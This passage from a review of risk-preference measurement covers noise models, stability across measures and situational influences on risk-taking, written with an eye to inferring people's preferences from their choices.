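Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and attributed the similar valuations of lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. They found that the similarity came from the 75% of participants who got comprehension questions wrong. These participants also chose plainly inferior options five to ten times as often as people in previous studies. The other 25% largely valued the mirrors correctly.

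Carelessness alone can produce the pattern. Suppose three-quarters of participants correctly value the mirror at $22.50 and the rest pick a random answer between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the overall average is $20, and likely gains seem undervalued. If the mirror is instead worth $2.50, the overall average is $5, and unlikely gains seem overvalued. The random answers shift the average only because the correct answer is near one end of the scale. The median answer is correct in both cases.

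In a reply, Oprea argues that the critics overestimate the confusion and that the median is a poor summary of these data. Even among the participants the critics trust, average valuations of mirrors depart from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory. Both sides can be right about the numbers if most careful participants value mirrors correctly and a minority make errors in that direction.

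Another of Oprea's experiments, which gave 113 university students more intensive training and five times the incentives, suggests that confusion is not the whole explanation. The fourfold pattern was smaller in both kinds of task, but it was still 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. For loss aversion, that figure fell to 54%, so a real dislike of losses could explain more of it. Even identical results in mirrors and lotteries would not rule out unusual tastes for risk, since different causes can produce similar valuations.

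### When more risk aversion looks like less

Noise can also distort the measurement of ordinary risk aversion in someone who maximises expected utility. The usual method assumes a utility curve with one unknown parameter, adds Boltzmann noise and looks for the parameter that best fits the choices. A common curve is

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r),

where r here stands for the degree of risk aversion. At r = 0 the person is risk-neutral, and at r = 1 the logarithm takes the formula's place.

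Suppose someone chooses between 50 for sure and an even chance of 100 or 10. At r = 2 the utility of x is −1/x, so the sure 50 has a utility of −0.02 and the gamble has −0.055. The gap is 0.035, and with β = 100 the model predicts that the person takes the sure 50 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3.5)), or 97%. At r = 5 the utility is −1/(4x⁴), so the gap is only about 0.0000125 and the predicted probability is 50%.

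| Risk aversion r | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble | Safe share, noise in utility (β = 100) | Safe share, noise in money (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43 | over 99.9% | 66% |
| 1 | 32 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 2 | 18 | 97% | 96% |
| 3 | 14 | 56% | 97% |
| 5 | 12 | 50% | 98% |

Someone with r = 5 would give up the gamble for as little as 12, yet with noise added to utility, the model predicts that they would choose the gamble over 50 about half the time. This happens because raising r shrinks all the utility differences between these amounts, while the noise stays the same size.

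Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) prove in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that this problem affects both this family of curves and another standard one, with any noise that is independent and identically distributed across options. For every pair of gambles in which one is riskier, there is a level of risk aversion beyond which the probability of choosing the riskier gamble rises as risk aversion increases further. Larger payoffs make the problem start at lower levels of risk aversion.

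As a result, one set of choices can fit two very different people. In the example, a safe share of 97% fits both r = 2 and an r of about 0.23. The first person values the gamble at 18, while the second values it at 49.9 and barely prefers the sure 50. The model also limits how high the estimate of r can go. If someone always takes the safe option, the most likely r under this model lies in the range where the predicted safe share is close to 100%, however much more risk-averse the person really is.

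Apesteguia and Ballester prefer to put the noise in r. On each occasion the person has a slightly different degree of risk aversion and chooses perfectly according to it, so a higher typical r always means more safe choices when one gamble is riskier than the other. They fitted both models to choices by 253 people from an earlier experiment. The estimated r was 0.66 with noise in utility, the standard method, and 0.75 with noise in r. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The standard method therefore underestimates risk aversion by more among the most risk-averse people.

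Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept this criticism of noise in expected utility but think the proposed standard is too strict. They describe two gambles with the same worst outcome, where one has a little extra risk added to its best outcomes. A moderately risk-averse person clearly prefers the gamble without the extra risk. An extremely risk-averse person looks almost only at the worst outcome, so they are nearly indifferent. The model can therefore reasonably predict choices closer to fifty-fifty as risk aversion increases, because the preference becomes weaker.

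This defence does not cover the choice between 50 for sure and the gamble, where the preference for the sure sum, measured in money, keeps getting stronger. For such choices, Keffert and Schweizer show that adding the noise to each option's money value solves the problem. The last column of the table uses this method with a β of 0.1 per unit of money, and the safe share rises steadily.

Estimating noise separately for each person also helps. To predict a safe share of 97% at r = 5, the model needs a β of about 281,000 instead of 100. When Keffert and Schweizer reanalysed the same earlier experiment with one β for everyone, the estimates of individual risk aversion were compressed into a narrow range. With a separate β for each person, the estimates mostly agreed with those from better-behaved models. Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work in inverse reinforcement learning often set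 β to 1 for everyone, which is therefore especially likely to mislead when people differ in risk aversion.

### Mistakes counted as willingness to take risks

Researchers can mistake errors for a risk attitude even without fitting a model. Many measure risk aversion by counting how often someone takes the safer option in a list of choices. Suppose a person prefers the safer option in 8 of 10 choices but guesses half the time. On average, they take it 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 times, so they seem more willing to take risks than they are. If the same person prefers the safer option in only 2 of 10 choices on another list, the same amount of guessing raises the expected count to 3.5 and makes them seem more cautious than they are.

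Random error may explain a long-running disagreement about intelligence and risk. Some researchers found that people with higher cognitive ability are less risk-averse, and others found the opposite. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 correlations from 30 studies to test whether ability changes how people evaluate risks or only how many errors they make. If it changes only the number of errors, the correlation between ability and risk aversion should depend on whether random answers in a given task look cautious or bold.

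Mechera-Ostrovsky and colleagues found no credible link between cognitive ability and risk aversion. In most tasks, random answers look like risk-seeking, and this bias in the tasks could explain the apparent correlations between ability and risk aversion. They warn that anything that increases errors, such as reduced attention or motivation, could produce the same false change in a person's measured preferences.

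## Does a person have one stable attitude to risk?

If each person has a single risk attitude, a learner can estimate it from a few choices between gambles and use it to predict how the person will insure a house or invest savings, now and years later. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues note in *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012) that economists routinely use estimates of risk aversion from one setting in models of another. Researchers can test this assumption by measuring the same people in several ways and at several times.

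### Three kinds of measure and two tests

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, sort the measures into three kinds:

- **Self-descriptions.** People rate how willing they are to take risks, either in general or in one area of life, such as driving.
- **Counts of risky acts.** People report how often they do something risky, for example how many alcoholic drinks they had in the past week.
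- **Choices.** People choose between gambles, or play a game such as pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst. The score is the share of risky choices or the number of pumps.

Only choices give everyone the same opportunity to take risks. A count of speeding offences is low for anyone who has no car.

If all these measures capture one lasting trait, people who score high on one should also score high on the others (agreement) and still score high years later (stability). Researchers express both as correlations. With bell-shaped scores, a correlation of 0.17 means that someone in the upper half on one measure has a 55% chance of being in the upper half on the other, compared with 50% for unrelated measures. The chance is 67% at a correlation of 0.5 and 80% at 0.8. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) gives 0.5 as the usual minimum for agreement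 and 0.8 as good evidence of stability over a week or two.

### What 358 measures show

Bagaïni and colleagues combined 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk attitude. To separate random error from real change, they modelled the test–retest correlation after t years as

reliability × (1 − c × (1 − sᵗ)).

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. The parameter c is the share of the reliable differences that can change, and s is the fraction of those changeable differences that persists from one year to the next. If reliability is 0.6, c is 0.5 and s is 0.8, random error limits the correlation to 0.6 even for two tests close together, and real change gradually lowers it to 0.4 for tests five years apart.

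| Kind of measure | Estimated reliability | Average correlation with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-descriptions | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Counts of risky acts | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Choices | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Self-descriptions and counts were somewhat less stable than the main personality traits. Choices were less reliable than any other psychological measure in the comparison, including measures of people's current feelings. Test–retest correlations for choices also fell less over time than those for self-descriptions and counts, so most of the instability was already present when the tests were close together. Counts varied widely around their average, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

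The measures agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.17 across all pairs. The average was 0.15 between self-descriptions and choices, 0.06 between self-descriptions and counts, and 0.02 between choices and counts. Measures agreed better when they were of the same kind or concerned the same area of life.

### A general factor that hardly reaches choices

Surveys rarely include many measures of risk attitude, so differences between surveys could blur comparisons between measures. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, avoided this problem by giving 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin the same 39 measures in a single day. They looked for a general factor, a single score per person that accounts for as much as possible of what the measures share.

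The researchers found a general factor that was very stable, with a test–retest correlation of 0.85 among 109 people who repeated everything six months later. It explained a substantial part of the differences between people in many self-descriptions and in some measures of how often people do something, such as smoking, but little or none of the differences in the choice tasks. Even with one another, those tasks had an average correlation of only 0.08. When the researchers ranked people on each task and averaged the ranks, the result looked almost the same as if the ranks had been random.

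The stable factor may reflect a bias shared by self-descriptions, as people who like to think of themselves as daring may say so on every questionnaire. Frey and colleagues reply with evidence from research on impulsivity, where descriptions by people who knew the participants correlated at about 0.5 with the participants' self-descriptions but at only about 0.1 with behavioural tasks. They suggest that people answer the questionnaires by recalling what they have done in real life. *How people know their risk preference* also treats self-descriptions as informative, and lists smoking, self-employment and owning shares among the behaviours that measures of risk preference help predict.

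### Insurance and retirement savings

Laboratory gambles are small and unfamiliar, so people might be more consistent when they make their own decisions about large sums of money. Insurance choices are a good test of this. Many policies have a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, and a lower deductible means a higher premium.

Suppose a household has a 5% chance each year of making one claim on its home insurance and the same chance on its car insurance. Lowering either deductible by $250 saves it an average of $12.50 a year. It pays $30 more for the lower deductible on the home but refuses to pay $15 more for the same reduction on the car. The first choice implies strong risk aversion and the second implies very little, so no single utility curve over total wealth fits both.

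In *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (2011), Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum applied this kind of test to real deductible choices and rejected the hypothesis of stable risk preferences. Many households appeared more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars. The test assumes that households maximise expected utility and know how likely they are to claim. If a household thinks it drives unusually safely and puts its chance of a car claim at 2%, it would expect the lower car deductible to save only $5. It could then refuse to pay $15 for that deductible even if it were just as risk-averse about its car as about its home. The result is therefore evidence against stable preferences, expected utility and correct beliefs all holding together, but it doesn't identify which of them failed.

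The same problem affects attempts to defend stability with a richer model. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, allowed several departures from expected utility and assumed stability to narrow down each household's preferences. This is a legitimate use of the assumption but not evidence for it.

Einav and colleagues asked the more modest question of whether people who take more risk than their coworkers in one area also do so in others. They studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, which replaced many of its benefit plans in 2004, so most employees had to choose again. Each employee made five insurance choices and decided how much of their retirement contributions to put into nearly risk-free funds. The options within each choice differed mainly in financial risk, so a preference for a particular doctor, for example,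 could not affect the results.

| Pair of choices | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.59 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.40 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.23 |
| Health insurance and retirement savings | 0.06 |
| Average of all 15 pairs | 0.19 |

These correlations understate how consistent people are, because each choice offered only a few options. Suppose 100 people are ranked from boldest to most cautious. One kind of insurance is so cheap that only the boldest 10 decline it, and another is so expensive that the boldest 90 decline it. The correlation between the two choices is only 0.11, even though each person's attitude to risk is the same in both.

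Einav and colleagues therefore compared the correlations with other benchmarks. An employee's other choices predicted a given insurance choice at least four times as well as age, sex, pay and other personal details did. They conclude that a general attitude to risk matters a good deal in insurance choices. Retirement savings choices were also partly predictable, but had little to do with how people insured themselves. Personal details explained 4.3% of the variation in savings choices, while all five insurance choices together explained 0.4%.

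The researchers also estimated how many employees could have made all six choices with one degree of risk aversion. They let the apparent size of the risks differ between areas, but by the same factor for everyone. Just over 30% of employees fit this model, which allows for no mistakes. About 30% would also fit if everyone had one fixed attitude but made an independent error in 18% of choices, and if any error broke the pattern. The result therefore doesn't show whether attitudes are unstable or whether they are stable and the choices are noisy.

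Choices that look stable over time can also be misleading. When the options stayed the same from one year to the next, employees' choices correlated at 0.85 to 0.9, presumably because many people never reconsidered. When the health plans changed between 2003 and 2004, the correlation was 0.20. A learner that watched someone renew the same policy for ten years could easily mistake inertia for a firm preference.

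Differences in stakes may explain part of the inconsistency. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared three choices of deductible with two choices of liability limit, the most an insurer will pay if the customer harms someone else. The order of households from bold to cautious was stable across choices with similar stakes, but not across those with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this.

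### Is the disagreement only measurement error?

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures even if both capture exactly the same trait. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

Two measures of the same trait with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 would correlate at only 0.39. The table applies the formula to the averages that Bagaïni and colleagues report. The results are rough because reliability varies widely within each kind of measure.

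| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Highest possible with this much error | Implied true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets of choices | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Two self-descriptions | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two counts | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Self-description and choices | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Self-description and count | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Choices and count | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

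Error alone could plausibly account for most of the disagreement between two sets of choices, which in these surveys were mostly about money. But a self-description and a count hardly agree even though both are fairly reliable, so error doesn't explain their low agreement.

Bagaïni and colleagues also tested whether pairs of more reliable measures agree better. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variance in agreement, while whether both measures concerned the same area of life explained 11.2%. They conclude that poor reliability is not the main reason the measures disagree. However, this test examines why some pairs agree better than others, not how much measurement error lowers agreement overall. The correction in the table addresses that more directly, and it supports their conclusion for most pairs, though not for two sets of choices.

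Even that exception may hold only for similar tasks. Frey and colleagues used a wider variety of tasks, including a balloon game, a card game and lotteries. Applying the same correction to their averages raises the correlation between choice tasks only from 0.08 to about 0.17. When they corrected each pair separately, the gap between choice tasks and the other two kinds of measure remained.

Even a high rate of switching between risk-averse and risk-seeking may reveal little about whether people's attitudes are stable, because measurement error alone can produce it. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* cites a comparison of six methods in which 88% of people switched at least once. The same percentage would be expected to switch if everyone had a fixed attitude and each method identified it correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors.

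### Do better measures predict real behaviour?

Another possibility is that researchers have measured the wrong feature of the utility curve. Risk aversion depends on how strongly the curve bends. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, also measured two finer features, prudence and temperance. Prudence is a preference for facing an unavoidable risk when one is better off. Temperance is a preference for facing independent risks in different situations rather than together.

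Suppose a person will have either €100 or €50, with even odds, and must add a coin flip that wins or loses €20 to one of the two cases. With square-root utility, the coin flip lowers expected utility in the chosen case by 0.05 if added to the €100 and by 0.15 if added to the €50. A prudent person adds it to the €100. Prudence corresponds to a positive third derivative of the utility curve, and temperance to a negative fourth derivative.

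The researchers had 658 pupils at four German schools make 18 choices between a sure payment and an even chance of either of two amounts. They estimated each pupil's utility curve from these choices without assuming a formula for it, and smoothed the curve more when the choices were inconsistent. The pupils also reported their everyday behaviour.

Risk aversion had no significant relation to health or financial behaviour, but pupils whose prudence was one standard deviation higher scored 0.14 standard deviations lower on unhealthy behaviour and 0.16 lower on smartphone addiction. Temperance was related to saving more and making fewer risky investments. These relationships persisted in checks for measurement error, random choices and probability weighting.

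The study also suggests why a simple question about willingness to take risks often predicts behaviour better than gambles do. Pupils' answers to the question had a correlation of −0.27 with both a simple measure of prudence and one of risk aversion, so the question may capture several features of the utility curve at once.

These results give some support to the idea that choices between gambles are related to behaviour outside the laboratory. However, the effects are small, and the pupils reported their own behaviour in the same session. Schneider and Sutter measured preferences only once, so their results do not show whether prudence is more stable than risk aversion.

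### One utility curve and one β

A Boltzmann model with a fixed utility curve and a small β can reproduce the low reliability of choices. The model is also consistent with the weak agreement between choices and counts of risky acts. Someone may smoke because they enjoy it and still dislike gambling with money, and a reward that includes the pleasure of smoking can represent both.

Choices about money are a harder test because this explanation doesn't apply to them. Noise alone would make people inconsistent, but it doesn't readily explain why their insurance choices predict one another fairly well but hardly predict their retirement savings choices. A fixed attitude to risk could still produce this result if people hold different beliefs about each risk or have savings elsewhere, so a learner would have to account for those beliefs and savings too.

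The usual utility formulas add a further restriction. With the curve x^(1−r) / (1−r), the single number r determines both risk aversion and prudence, so a more risk-averse person must also be more prudent at the same level of wealth. Among the German pupils, the two correlated at only 0.56. The formula also ranks equally wealthy people in the same order of caution at every stake size, which does not fit the insurance choices with very different stakes. A more flexible curve could remove both restrictions while still giving each person one fixed utility function, but the learner would need more data to estimate it.

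A learner also needs to know how cautious people are in each setting, not only how they rank. If everyone were twice as cautious about their home as about their car, households would rank the same in both and the correlation could be perfect, but a curve fitted to car insurance would still give the wrong prediction for every home.

Suppose an assistant sees that an Alcoa employee bought more health cover than most colleagues, infers a cautious utility curve, and moves the employee's retirement contributions into the risk-free funds. At a correlation of 0.06, an employee in the more cautious half for health insurance has about a 52% chance of being in the more cautious half for savings, which is little better than a coin toss. The assistant could avoid this mistake by fitting a separate curve for savings, but it would first need to observe savings choices, because the insurance choices would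 tell it almost nothing about them.

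## What makes the same person take more or less risk?

Even a learner with a separate utility curve for each setting usually treats the curves as fixed over time. If someone takes less risk this year than last, their attitude to risk may have changed, or they may be poorer or expect worse odds. For example, the person with square-root utility who gambles with €1,000 in hand takes the sure €50 once the €1,000 is gone, even though their utility curve has not changed. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, concludes from a review of the evidence that risk preferences are moderately stable but shift with age, with crises and disasters, and with emotions and stress. Some studies of these shifts cannot rule out changes in wealth or beliefs, and some well-known effects have not replicated.

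### Earlier wins and losses

In *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, Thaler and Johnson (1990) used real money to study how earlier wins and losses affect the next gamble. People took more risk after a win, which the paper calls the house money effect. *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* explains that gamblers who are ahead count a loss as a smaller gain until their winnings run out. After a loss, people usually took less risk, unless the gamble gave them a chance to win back what they had lost. This exception is called the break-even effect.

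Richard Thaler published short versions of these problems in 1999. Of people who imagined having just won $30, 70% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $9. Only 40% accepted it when they imagined having just lost $30. But when the choice after that loss was between a sure $10 and a one-in-three chance of winning back the $30, 60% gambled. *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, a registered replication, found that 28%, 17% and 24% gambled. The order was the same, but in each case most people refused to gamble, and the difference between 28% and 24% could be due to chance.

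Some of the evidence for the house money effect may reflect the effect of gifts rather than winnings. *Windfall Gains and House Money* separates money won by taking a risk from money participants are given, such as a fee for showing up. Gifts consistently made people more willing to take risks, but winnings did so much less often. *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?* (Suhonen and Saastamoinen, 2018) found that people betting on horse races made riskier bets after wins and safer ones after losses. However, winning may also make bettors more confident in their ability to pick horses, and that change in beliefs could explain part of the result.

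Contestants on a television show had less room for such beliefs. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) studied 151 contestants in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. In the Dutch version, 26 briefcases contain prizes from €0.01 to €5 million. The contestant picks one and then opens the others over several rounds, ruling out the prizes inside them. After each round, a banker offers a sure sum for the contestant's briefcase.

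One Dutch contestant, Frank, opened the briefcase with the last large prize, and the average of the remaining prizes fell from €102,006 to €2,508. Two rounds later he turned down €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, worth €5,005 on average, and got €10.

Post and colleagues called contestants losers if even the best possible next pick would leave their average remaining prize in the lowest third for that round, and winners if even the worst pick would leave it in the highest third. In the Dutch show, losers accepted 14% of offers, even though the banker's offers to them were relatively generous. Winners accepted 25%, and everyone else accepted 31%.

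Smaller sums alone probably don't explain why the losers were bolder, because winners were playing for larger sums and were no more cautious than the middle group. In classroom versions of the game, a tenfold difference in prizes also had less effect than earlier luck. Selection may still play a part, since bold contestants stay in the game longer.

Prospect theory can explain both groups if the reference point adjusts slowly. Suppose the briefcase contains €25,000 or €75,000, with even odds. The table uses the 1992 value function, with its extra weight on losses, and leaves out probability weighting.

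| What the contestant compares the prizes with | Sure sum worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|
| €50,000, the current average | €44,169 |
| €75,000, after falling from higher prospects | €52,255 |
| €25,000, after rising from lower prospects | €47,745 |

An offer of €46,000 would therefore tempt only the contestant whose reference point is the current average. For the Dutch show, a model of this kind predicted 85% of decisions correctly, compared with 76% for noisy expected utility, which has two fewer free parameters. Expected utility could also fit the decisions if the utility curve bent both ways and changed with earlier outcomes, and Post and colleagues do not claim to have refuted every form of it.

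### Paper losses and settled losses

Some studies find that people take more risk after a loss, and others find that they take less. *The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) attributes the difference to whether the person has settled the loss or still has it only on paper.

In the experiment, participants had an envelope of cash and bet up to $2 on each of four rolls of a die. Each bet had a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake. After the third roll, one group handed over the money they had lost, while the other only saw the amount on a screen. Both groups then bet on the fourth roll. They had similar losses and faced the same odds, so neither wealth nor beliefs about the die can easily explain a difference in their final bets.

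*Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) repeated the experiment in euros with 203 people and also examined those who were ahead after three rolls. The table shows the average change in stake from the third bet to the fourth.

| | On paper | Settled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three losses, Imas | +$0.23 | −$0.15 | $0.38 |
| After three losses, Merkle and colleagues | +€0.04 | −€0.12 | €0.16 |
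| After a net gain, Merkle and colleagues | +€0.13 | −€0.09 | €0.22 |

For losses, the difference in the new data was less than half as large and not statistically significant on its own, though it was significant in the combined data from both studies. The original effect came mainly from participants betting more after paper losses, which the new participants did not do.

The effect also seems to require bets with a small chance of a large gain. Merkle and colleagues found no sign of it among 304 people whose bets won half the time or five times in six. Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, likewise found little difference in risk-taking after paper and settled results when large losses were rare and small gains common. In that experiment, people took more risk after a gain and less after a loss.

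Outside the laboratory, *Fully Closed* studied investors who had to sell because their mutual fund closed. They reinvested 83% of the money after a gain but only 40% after a loss. Taxes and portfolio rebalancing do not explain the difference. However, investors who lost money may have reinvested less because they came to expect lower returns from funds.

### The range of recent payoffs

In 2003 Neil Stewart and colleagues asked people to pick from a list the sure sum they valued as much as a gamble. People shown lower sums picked lower sums. In another experiment, the gamble that people preferred depended strongly on which other gambles were available. Wealth and odds were the same in all conditions. People may have read the list as a hint about what the gamble was worth, or they may have had no fixed value in mind and judged each amount against the others.

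In 2022, Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin tested how recently seen amounts affect risk taking. Participants repeatedly chose between a sure sum and a gamble, with payoffs drawn from either a narrow or a wide range. A given difference in payoffs affected their choices more when the range was narrow. In a separate task, they were faster and more accurate at comparing numbers they had seen often. Frydman and Jin attribute these results to efficient coding, the idea that the brain has limited capacity for representing amounts and uses more of it on common ones.

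If errors have a fixed size, Khaw, Li and Woodford's model of noisy perception predicts that people respond more strongly when they expect amounts to vary more. People instead respond less strongly, which suggests that the errors grow as the range widens.

### Odds from a description and odds from experience

In most of these experiments people read the odds, but in daily life they often learn them by trying things out. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues compared these two ways of learning the odds in a study of 100 students. Half read a description of each pair of options. The other half pressed buttons on a screen to draw sample outcomes, free of charge and as often as they liked, and then made one choice that counted.

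| Choice | After reading the odds | After drawing samples |
|---|---|---|
| An 80% chance of 4 over a sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| A 10% chance of 32 over a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| A sure loss of 3 over a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |

The first row is a scaled-down version of the first pair in the common ratio problem, and the usual preference for the sure amount reversed among people who drew samples. In all three rows, the rare outcome influenced the samplers less than the readers. Prospect theory's overweighting of small chances describes the readers much better than the samplers.

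Beliefs explain much of the gap, because people drew few samples, with a median of 15 across both options. In seven draws from one option, an outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear 48% of the time. Someone who has never seen the 32 may reasonably conclude that the option pays nothing, and would then choose the sure 3 under any increasing utility curve. A learner that assumes this person knows the true odds will wrongly attribute the choice to risk aversion.

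In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, Dirk Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. Some of the gap remained when people's samples matched the true odds almost exactly, and there were signs that people weighted the odds differently when one option was safe. Correcting the learner's assumptions about people's beliefs would therefore remove most of the problem in such tasks, but probably not all of it.

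### Crises, disasters and the pandemic

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales surveyed clients of an Italian bank in 2007 and again in June 2009, after the financial crisis. Dorlöchter and Amann report in *Risk preferences and economic shocks* that risk aversion rose both among clients who had lost money and among those who had not. A fall in wealth therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Guiso and colleagues suggest fear as an explanation. In a separate experiment, they found that students became more cautious after watching a scene from a horror film.

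Martin Weber and colleagues surveyed British online investors between September 2008 and June 2009. Changes in how much risk these investors took were associated with changes in the risks and returns they expected, while measures of their risk preferences stayed about the same.

Dorlöchter and Amann tried to isolate the effect of losing money by holding beliefs fixed. They asked 194 students to imagine investing all their wealth in an asset that would leave them with either 240% or 90% of it, at various stated odds. The students named the sure sum that would be equally attractive, then imagined losing 20% of their wealth and answered again. Only 19% became more risk-averse than their earlier answers predicted. This supports the view that investors became cautious because they expected worse prospects, but an imagined loss may not produce the fear that a real crisis does.

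Alain Cohn and colleagues had tested fear more directly in 2015. They asked financial professionals to imagine a stock market crash or a boom, then decide how much of 200 Swiss francs to put into an asset that would pay 2.5 times the investment or nothing, with even odds. Those who had imagined a crash invested 0.42 standard deviations less, so a randomly chosen person from the boom group would invest more than one from the crash group about 62% of the time. The stated odds were the same for both groups, and neither had gained or lost any money.

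Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, could not reproduce the effect in four online experiments with 1,939 people. Their first task produced little emotion, so they changed it to provoke stronger fear, but still found no significant effect on risk-taking. Where the task changed people's general mood, those who felt better took more risk, but they found no evidence that fear was the cause. König-Kersting and Trautmann found no effect in students. The original result may have been a chance finding or an overestimate, or it may hold only for professional investors. Alempaki and colleagues also paid participants much less than the original study did, at most $5 on top of a small fee.

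The evidence on natural disasters is mixed too. Alessandra Cassar and colleagues found that Thai villagers affected by the 2004 tsunami were more risk-averse. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Chie Hanaoka and colleagues found that men in harder-hit areas had become more willing to take risks, and the change lasted at least five years. The Japanese study has the advantage of measuring the same people before and after the disaster.

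The Covid-19 pandemic can appear to have raised or lowered people's willingness to take risks, depending on the question they are asked. In *On the Stability of Risk Preferences*, Adema, Nikolka and colleagues (2021) surveyed 303 students in Czechia, India, Mexico and Spain in 2019 and again in the winter of 2020–21. The students' average willingness to take risks, self-rated from 0 to 10, fell from 5.98 to 5.59. But the amount they would invest out of €100 in a gamble with even odds of paying 2.5 times the investment or nothing rose from about €42 to €48.

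Changed beliefs could explain the lower ratings, since the general question also covers health, and going out had become more dangerous. They do not readily explain the students' choices in the gamble, because its odds were stated, but changes in the students' finances might. There was no comparison group that escaped the pandemic, so other changes in the students' lives could also be responsible. Adema and colleagues add that large household surveys in Germany found a modest fall in self-rated willingness to take risks, especially among people with severe financial losses.

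### Lifetime experience and age

Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel studied longer-lasting effects in 2011, using surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007. For each person, they calculated a weighted average of the stock market returns since birth. The weight on the return from k years ago is proportional to

(age − k)^λ,

so a positive λ makes recent years count more. With a λ of 1.5, close to their estimates, last year's return counts almost four times as much for a 50-year-old as the return from 30 years ago. People who had lived through better returns reported more willingness to take financial risks and were more likely to own shares.

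These people had also come to expect higher returns. The pattern could therefore arise even if their utility curve stayed fixed, because their beliefs depended too much on personal experience. The study also compares people of different generations, who may differ in other ways.

Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, followed people in the Netherlands for up to 15 years and separated lasting changes in risk aversion from measurement error. The error made up more than 30% of the variation. Risk aversion changed so slowly that Salamanca considers it stable over a few years, and unexpected lasting shifts were tiny. The large year-to-year differences in a person's answers are therefore mostly a poor guide to how their preferences are changing.

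Age has at most a small average effect. *Aging and Financial Risk-Taking* (Ordali and Rapallini, 2024) combined 95 estimates from 49 studies. The correlation between age and risk aversion was 0.056 when people described their own risk-taking and 0.052 when they chose between gambles. For tasks in which people have to learn the odds, such as the balloon game, the correlation was −0.002, though results varied widely between studies.

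Even these small averages may be too high. For self-descriptions, two of the 41 estimates, 0.75 and 0.43, account for about half of the average. For gambles, a correction for unpublished studies lowers the correlation from 0.052 to 0.024. Studies of self-descriptions that took people's health into account also tended to find a weaker link with age, so illness may explain some of the apparent effect of age.

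### Which shifts could a change in β produce?

A change in β can strengthen or weaken a preference but not reverse it, which fits the effect of the payoff range well. If β falls from 1 to 0.5 when the range widens, an option that is better by 1 gets 62% of the choices instead of 73%. A learner could represent this by letting β depend on the amounts the person has recently seen.

More random answers would push both pandemic averages in the observed directions, even though the results look contradictory. The ratings moved towards 5, the middle of their scale, and the investments moved towards €50. The sizes of the changes fit less well. If random answers alone caused the shift in the ratings, about 40% of the students would have had to answer at random, and the standard deviation would have grown from 2.0 to about 2.6, but it barely changed. For the investments, about 80% would have had to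 answer at random. A lower β could therefore explain part of the shift, but hardly all of it.

In the game show, raising β by a factor of about 2.3 would lower the share of accepted offers from 31% to 14% if refusing was the better option and the gap in value stayed the same. But the contestants with the worst luck generally refused offers above the average remaining prize. Accepting such an offer is the better choice for anyone who is risk-neutral or risk-averse, so no β makes refusal the majority response. The model needs a different utility curve or a reference point that depends on what happened earlier. A change in β could reproduce the smaller stakes after a settled loss, but there is no obvious reason why handing over money would make people choose more precisely, so a new reference point is a more natural explanation.

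When people learn the odds from experience instead of being told them, the share taking the 80% chance of 4 rises from 36% to 88%. A model with a fixed utility curve and the true odds cannot produce this shift by changing β, because changing β cannot move the share across one half. A system that infers preferences from these choices has to model what each person has seen, and perhaps also how they weight it.

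When a crisis or lifetime experience changes how much risk someone takes, the main difficulty is telling whether it changed their beliefs or their utility. An investor who sells shares because they now expect a crash behaves just like one who has become more afraid of losses. Gambles with stated odds can help separate these explanations. If the investor is as willing as before to take such gambles, and their wealth hasn't changed, pessimism about shares is more likely. If they now turn down gambles they used to accept, their utility curve or reference point may have changed, or they may no longer trust the stated odds.

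## How wrong is the inferred reward when the person is biased?

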